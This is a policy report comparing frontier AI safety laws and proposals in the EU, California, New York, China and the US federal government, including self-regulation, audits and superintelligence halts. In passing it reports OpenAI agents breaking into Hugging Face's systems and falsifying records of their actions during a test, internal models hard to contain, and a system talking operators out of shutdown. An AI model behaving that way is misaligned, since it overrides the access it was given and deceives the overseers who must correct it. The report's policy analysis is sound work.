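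SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs the model throughout might therefore fall outside the definition, even if the damage is the same. The law also leaves out political manipulation, one of the four risks in the European Code.

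New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced most of the original text with language close to that of California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the new version on 27 March 2026.

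The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), still goes further than California's in several ways, though it has no whistleblower section. Frameworks must describe the company's methods "in detail". Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement naming their owners and a contact, and they must pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, without new legislation.

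| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, and other systemic risks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, through one of three routes | Same as California |
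| Framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published, with limited redactions | Published, with limited redactions and more detail |
| Testing | State-of-the-art tests, normally with independent evaluators | Company chooses its methods and publishes a summary | Same as California |
| Security | Protection against at least skilled criminals and insiders | Company describes how it protects unreleased weights | Same as California |
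| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law; Code discourages retaliation | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks | No section of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

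### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

New York's incident deadlines look stricter than Europe's, but they apply to fewer events. Both American laws count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign government copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might not have to tell either American state. The European Code gives developers five days to report such a theft after learning that their model was involved.

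The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a harder case. It killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. However, the American definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI might have had to report them on that ground. A company's lawyers could dispute what counts as "materially increased" risk. Legislators could avoid this dispute by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage.

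The reports would go to public authorities. None of these three instruments requires the developer to warn the victim, although data protection or other laws might. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach until months later, which is a good reason to add that duty. Gaps in reporting are common. Qiao and colleagues studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

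California gives strong whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The European Code lists a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers as an example of a healthy risk culture, and its drafters wanted the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

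For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable model. Other legal claims may matter more. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

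### The federal challenge to state laws

The Trump administration objects to states having different AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal those laws. Overriding them (pre-emption) generally requires a federal statute, a regulation made under one, or a court ruling. New York enacted the RAISE Act after the order. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 cannot override a state statute either.

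Under both state laws, the state can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. This avoids duplicate paperwork and keeps the state requirements in force while Congress debates its own bills. If a federal law cancelled the state rules without an equivalent replacement, Americans would depend on voluntary promises and on whatever developers disclosed to comply with European law.

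### China's binding rules and its guidance

China regulates AI mainly through the services companies offer to the public. Its binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful training data, keep prohibited content out of their products and deal with complaints. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Separate binding rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

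The Interim Measures have no compute or revenue threshold, so they can cover a small company's public chatbot. They explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a very capable model that stays in a laboratory.

Chinese guidance is in some ways more specific than Western law. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical targets, including a refusal rate of at least 95% on a sample of questions that a model should not answer. The document is formally guidance, but a company preparing for a security assessment has good reason to follow it. The targets make compliance easy to check, but most of them concern prohibited content, so a model could meet them while remaining capable of a serious cyberattack.

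China also deals with frontier risks most directly through guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the same committee helped to publish in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological and other weapons, but it does not bind developers. The report by Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, is not binding either. They define frontier AI by its capabilities instead of a fixed compute threshold, and note that what counts as frontier AI also depends on the tools and permissions a system has. They also want developers to set capability thresholds in advance. If China made this guidance binding, its rules would be much more like the European Code.

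### When the duties begin

A law can start to apply when a developer begins training a model, when its staff begin using it, or when the developer releases it. The choice matters more as companies use their models to write software and do research long before anyone outside the company sees those models.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI each had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

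Employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and the two companies' internal models may turn out to be easier to control than some staff expect. But if a law applied only on release, the companies would not have to test these models, secure them or tell a regulator that they existed. Such a law would also encourage secrecy, because a company could avoid its requirements by keeping a model in-house and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, supports this view.

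The European rules deal with part of this problem. PPC Land explains that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of expecting it to. Companies that follow the Code also run lighter tests during development and must judge the risks acceptable before they continue. But the AI Act itself excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The Commission might struggle to enforce these duties if a company never intended to sell a model in Europe.

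California's law covers more of what a company does internally. A business becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed 10^26 operations. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In New York, developers need the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

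But officials receive only a summary of the developer's own conclusions, and the public receives less. A company must publish a detailed report on a model only when it deploys the model, that is, makes it available to outsiders for purposes other than development or evaluation. If the models that Axios described exceed 10^26 operations, California should have received summaries of any assessments of the risk from using them, but neither company would have had to publish a report on them.

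An obvious objection to earlier duties is that they would slow research. Developers produce many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them, and a regulator could not review each one. The regulator would also have to protect valuable secrets. A law can limit the burden by matching the duty to what the developer is about to do. A developer starting a very large training run might only have to notify the regulator and adequately protect the weights. Before letting the model write code for the company's own systems or run unsupervised for hours, the developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities and have someone try to break the containment. Safeguards against malicious customers could wait until release.

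Reports on a fixed schedule may also arrive too late. An internal model could cross a capability threshold the day after its developer filed a summary, and California might not learn of it for three months. Requiring developers to report within days of a model crossing a threshold would shorten that delay without adding paperwork for models that stay below it.

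## Choosing who writes the standards and who checks compliance

A duty to report when a model crosses a threshold works only if somebody notices that it has. If the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, officials who receive no report can't tell whether the model is harmless or the developer didn't test it thoroughly. So it matters who sets the test, who sees the model and who can stop a release. Governments can divide these powers in four main ways.

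| Arrangement | Who sets the test | Who sees the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The developer | The developer and anyone it invites | The developer |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry-funded body, under a government supervisor | The body's own examiners | The body, subject to appeal |
| Government regulator | A public agency | The agency's staff and contractors | The agency, subject to the courts |
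| Private auditors under public rules | The government, or a body it approves | An auditor, usually one the developer pays | Usually the government, acting on the auditor's findings |

The United States tried or debated a version of each in 2026.

### Voluntary testing under pressure

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. It directed agencies to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government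 choose those partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence.

An earlier version had asked for 90 days. The administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that was highly capable in biology but mediocre at computer security could escape the designation. Keeping the benchmarks classified prevents developers from training for the test, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

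Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amounted to licensing without a law. A company has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request when a rival's product has just been withdrawn.

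The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not see what a model had to do to pass. The think tank imagines a president giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a model whose maker had offended the White House. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review.

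The episode shows that a government can act quickly in an emergency. Both restrictions were gone by the end of July, after informal negotiations. But the companies had no published test to prepare for, and the public had no way to judge whether the government had been too strict or too lenient.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July, Hassabis proposed a more formal plan, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its reviews, held up to 30 days before release, would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Its staff would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails.

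The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Frontier developers would help write the first ones, so they would initially know a good deal about what their models would be tested on. Hassabis expects the body to eventually develop its own tests, which developers would not see in advance. The rules could also cover foreign and openly published models, and the body might coordinate a slowdown among developers in an emergency.

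The proposal quickly won praise from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which would put the watchdog under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

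None of these plans explained in much detail how the organisation would enforce its rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in the steps:

- Every frontier developer would have to join. Technical staff would draft the rules, and a board would vote on them.
- A federal agency would have to approve each rule before it took effect. It could also ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation failed to produce an adequate one.
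- Separate enforcement staff would examine developers throughout the life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.
- A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle. A formal decision could go on appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

The agency's power to write a rule itself matters because, without it, members would do best to adopt only the minimum that the statute required. Thomas would also require models to pass safety tests before developers used them internally. Hassabis's review applies before release, so it could miss a model that a company kept for its own research.

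An executive order could create only part of this. Thomas suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version, and could make federal contracts depend on following its standards. But Congress would have to pass a law to compel developers to join and to give the rules legal force.

### The case for speed and expertise

Thomas argues for a private body mainly because it could hire people the government can't afford. He estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. He would pay the staff through a levy on companies that supply computing power. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of computing sales would raise $100 million, enough for 100 such engineers.

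The US government appears to be struggling to hire technical staff. Trump launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit them, including cybersecurity specialists, but Defense One found that it had taken on just ten people by late May.

Federal rule-making is also slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the plan partly because frontier AI "moves on a different clock". But a year earlier, the same publication ran an article that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

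Supporters disagree about whether other countries would trust such a body. The law professor Kevin Frazier suggests, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), that foreign governments may accept independent evaluations more readily than evaluations by the US government alone. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), expect American allies to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American organisation set international standards. Trust abroad may depend on whether foreign experts can inspect the body's methods.

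Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency high salaries, industry funding and quicker procedures, but argues that it has never given a direct regulator all three, while it has repeatedly created private bodies that have them. This argument depends on what Congress is likely to do, which a large enough AI disaster could change.

### Can the industry's own regulator be independent?

Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that self-regulatory organisations can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

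This danger is worse than in finance because there are so few frontier developers. FINRA has thousands of members, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) points out, while an AI version might start with six. If each paid an equal share, a single company would provide about 17% of the budget, and a threat to withhold it would be hard to ignore. Thomas's levy would reduce this leverage by collecting money from suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers.

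The composition of the board matters at least as much. FINRA's has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so if two public governors came to share the industry's outlook, the industry's side would have a majority. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift". Thomas would require every new governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He thinks this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry veto the people meant to restrain it.

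Thomas argues that any supervising government agency is now subject to political control, because the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A private board with sole power to remove its own members would be better protected from a change of administration, but harder for voters to correct if it did its job badly.

Choosing the agency to supervise a self-regulatory body is difficult too. The SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that already evaluates AI models.

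### The constitutional objection

An organisation that could keep a model off the market would hold a power that normally belongs to government. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, explains that Congress generally can't give coercive power to a private body without supervising its use. Courts have allowed private organisations to help with regulation as long as public officials keep the final authority.

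FINRA already faces this limit. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. Expulsion would effectively have put the firm out of business. Blocking a frontier model could likewise cost a developer billions of dollars.

Frazier argues that loose government supervision of a private regulator may be unconstitutional, while close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private regulator was supposed to avoid. He finds that American securities regulation moved steadily toward close supervision. Under the 1934 law, exchanges largely governed themselves, while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. By 1975, gaps in the exchanges' performance had led Congress to give the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary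 decisions.

This history gives reason to doubt that a private AI regulator would stay nimble. But the private bodies kept their expertise and still did much of the daily work, so the history doesn't show that the model failed. Thomas would have the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and keep its own power to enforce the rules, which covers most of the controls that Frazier considers necessary.

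Frazier would go further and split the work among several specialist bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, and only public officials could make the final decision to block a release or impose a penalty. Competing evaluators might find better methods, though Frazier acknowledges that developers could choose the most lenient one. Loss of control fits his plan less easily, because no existing agency specialises in it and Frazier does not assign it to one. An agent that breaks into a health database while doing medical research could also fall under two bodies or neither.

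### A regulator that can refuse permission

The companies disagree about how much power a public regulator should have. In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

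Under OpenAI's plan, some models would go untested if the evaluator were understaffed. If five developers each submitted four models a year and one team needed 30 days for each, the team could finish about 12 of the 20. The other eight would go on sale without a completed evaluation. Under a plan that required approval, the same shortage would delay those eight models, giving developers a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the evaluator. But the delay could also keep a useful, safe model off the market for months.

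Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessor might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. To run one, the government would need model access, testing methods and skilled staff that it mostly lacks. Khan also finds that OpenAI's plan relies on measurements that don't yet exist, including an agreed test for loss of control, and would have CAISI develop them with the companies it was measuring.

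Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act followed. The Center for American Progress describes both as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the president's power over releases. In mid-September the Senate was still working on its own framework.

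The order in which parts of a federal law take effect could matter as much as their content. Congress can cancel state laws with a single sentence, and Khan warns that it might do so years before anyone has built the tests and institutions to replace them. A simple safeguard would be to keep each state requirement in force until its federal equivalent is operating.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), 20 organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond the federal minimum. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary disclosure, because neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following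 their own commitments.

Lawfare reports that 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, but this doesn't show which of the four arrangements they would choose.

### The White House accord

Thirteen days after the letter, the administration chose company pledges. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

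- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

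The layers are sensible, and the second might have caught some of the year's failures. But the accord created no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. Those involved disagreed about what it achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility.

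The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed to some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. The last column below is an assessment of how easily an outsider could check each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
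| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That a team exists, but hardly whether anyone listens to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
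| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the committee met, though a company that only "aims" to meet breaks no promise if it doesn't |

The accord may be a step towards a self-regulatory organisation, since it encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC, where he oversaw FINRA. In October the Council on Foreign Relations expected him to let the six companies set up such a body. It warned that nobody would trust the companies if they alone defined safety and judged their own compliance.

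### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

The case for relying on pledges depends on how well companies have kept them, and the record is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of a published threshold, but took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Anthropic disclosed its missing biological filters, but had not noticed the gap for eleven months. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

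These cases don't establish how often companies keep their promises, because the cases that become public tend to be dramatic failures or achievements that a company wants to advertise. Counting broken promises is also harder when a company changes its pledge. Anthropic made its promise about training dangerous models more conditional, so a reviewer might find a violation of the original policy but not of the current one.

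Any score also depends on how the reviewer treats missing evidence. Suppose a company made ten promises, and outsiders can confirm that it kept four and broke one but can't find out about the other five. If the reviewer counts the unknowns as failures, the company scores 40%. If the reviewer leaves them out, it scores 80%. The first score partly measures how much the company publishes, while under the second method a company can raise its score by hiding its failures. A useful scorecard would show the unknowns separately and judge each promise as the company originally worded it.

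The commitments of 3 December are easier to check than most because they have deadlines. But a company could meet all five on time and still have weak controls, so the auditor has to find out whether the controls work.

### What makes an audit worth having

Private auditing could combine public authority with private expertise. Hadfield and Clark, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Hadfield and Clark thought legislatures lacked the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that relying too much on industry self-regulation would not hold companies accountable to the public.

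Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. In a hypothetical example, an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports a serious failure. If it keeps quiet, it has a 5% chance of getting caught and paying a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, a quarter of the annual income it would lose by reporting the failure. To make the expected penalty match that income, the government would have to raise the chance of detection to 20% or the penalty to $200 million. It could also assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy, so that an auditor would not lose the client by reporting a failure.

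Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting companies pay for shared testing equipment, but having only neutral funders pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", which is the most sensitive decision. This would help keep the definitions independent of industry, although somebody would still have to find enough neutral money.

An independent auditor also needs access. Companies currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An auditor who asks awkward questions may be refused next time. Even a cooperative company can set narrow limits, as OpenAI did when its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the role of training from the Hugging Face investigation. A law could give accredited auditors a right of access to models (including internal ones), test records and staff, with strict rules to protect secrets. Auditors would then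 need excellent security themselves, because anyone who broke into an auditor's systems could learn about several companies' unreleased models.

A stated criterion is just as necessary. Khan points out that under OpenAI's federal plan, annual audits would test whether a company had followed its own framework. Suppose one company promises to block 99% of dangerous requests and another promises 90%. If both block 95%, the first fails its audit and the second passes, so companies would learn to promise less. The accord has a similar problem because companies write the minimum standards for their own controls. They have until the end of January to settle those standards, but they must hire their auditors by the end of December.

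Finally, someone outside the company has to see the result. Some redaction is reasonable, because full publication could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. But the redaction categories in OpenAI's plan are broad enough to cover almost anything, and the annual audit wouldn't check what the company had left out. Khan recommends filing a complete version with a regulator and letting an independent official settle disputes about redactions. The public version should at least state the auditor's name, the criterion, the limits on access and the conclusion.

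Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the findings in the summer.

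## Standards proposed for AGI and superintelligence

A late audit is still useful if the company can correct the problems the auditor finds. Some researchers expect late audits to stop being useful once AI systems are capable enough, because a system that could resist correction might pass the audit and then prevent anyone from switching it off.

Capability thresholds have a related weakness, because they assume the required safeguards exist. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November from the director and research director of the UK AI Security Institute. They told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. If they are right, a regulator who demands adequate safeguards against loss of control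 must either ban the model or accept safeguards that may fail.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the difficulty to how developers make these systems. Training determines the values of hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a chosen goal. An auditor also cannot look up the goal a model already has, and must infer it from the model's behaviour, which a capable system may change during a test.

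OpenAI has a different worry, that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). For example, a government that can't follow the reasoning behind an AI system's economic plan can accept or refuse the plan but can't correct it.

Thresholds may still work. If AI ability grows gradually, as Shah and colleagues expect, developers may be able to repair their safeguards with each generation of models. But in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Several proposals would therefore require developers to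 stop at some point until their safeguards catch up.

### Stricter proof for more autonomous and general systems

In Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the non-profit treats AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and counts how many of three traits a system has to a high degree:

- A strongly autonomous system carries out tasks with many steps, or takes complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight.
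- A strongly general system has a wide range of uses, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new tasks.
- A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. If it is also general, it must do so across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
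| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system fail |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Official approval of an estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
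| 4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | A ban until countries agree to lift it | The same ban |

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is in Tier 1 because it excels at one task but is neither autonomous nor general. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2 because it is general and reasons at an expert level.

A driverless taxi that drove as well as an expert would also reach Tier 2. The institute counts autonomous vehicles as strongly autonomous but not general. The taxi company could plausibly meet the Tier 2 requirement using the cars' driving record. For example, about 300 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. A developer of a model like o3 would find the requirement much harder to meet, because nobody has a comparable record for the worst harms the model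 could cause.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belong in Tier 3 because they worked for days without close supervision and ran on general models more capable than o3. Tier 3 would have required OpenAI to get its safety plan approved before training them and to prove they were controllable before deploying them. If the AI Security Institute is right that no known method makes a model reliably follow its developers' intentions, no company could supply that proof today, and Tier 3 would in effect ban many of the agents that companies already sell.

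The word "autonomous" leaves a loophole, as it does in OpenAI's definition of AGI. A company could move the same model down to Tier 2 by having a person approve each important step, and a customer could then write a short program that approves every step automatically. To close this loophole, the authority would have to classify a model by the most autonomous system that users could easily build from it.

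The scheme also assigns tiers by the number of traits a system has rather than by how dangerous it is. The institute lists MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in Tier 2. A narrow program that excelled at designing toxins would be in Tier 1, with no duties before training. A Tier 1 audit would examine the toxin designer before release, but someone could steal it before the audit, so separate rules for dangerous subjects would still be necessary.

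The most serious objection is that a proof only establishes what its specification describes, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "resisting" shutdown. A system could be proven never to touch its off switch and still talk the operator out of using it. The institute replies that AI will soon be able to write code along with proofs that the code meets its specification, so developers could replace an opaque network with software that people can verify. AI has become better at writing proofs, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Narrower proofs, such as a proof that no command can leave a test environment without a signed approval, look more achievable and would have been useful in July.

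The authorities would look for breaches mostly by examining what companies submit. The institute doesn't explain how the authorities would discover an unregistered training run.

### Halting before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, considers regulation inadequate because neither developers nor regulators know how to align advanced AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could continue to use existing AI that is safe. The halt is meant to begin before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

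MIRI's *Summary* bases the agreement's limits on training compute, not on tests of ability. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. Larger runs would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

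The coalition would enforce the limits on training by controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about 15 days to reach the reporting limit of 10^22 operations and four years to reach the ban at 10^24.

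To begin verification, intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, compulsory reports and whistleblower tips. New chips would be easier to track because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing models.

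This last check may be the hardest because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to help distinguish the two, but the coalition would still have to develop them. Until then, it could close any facility it couldn't verify and limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast connections.

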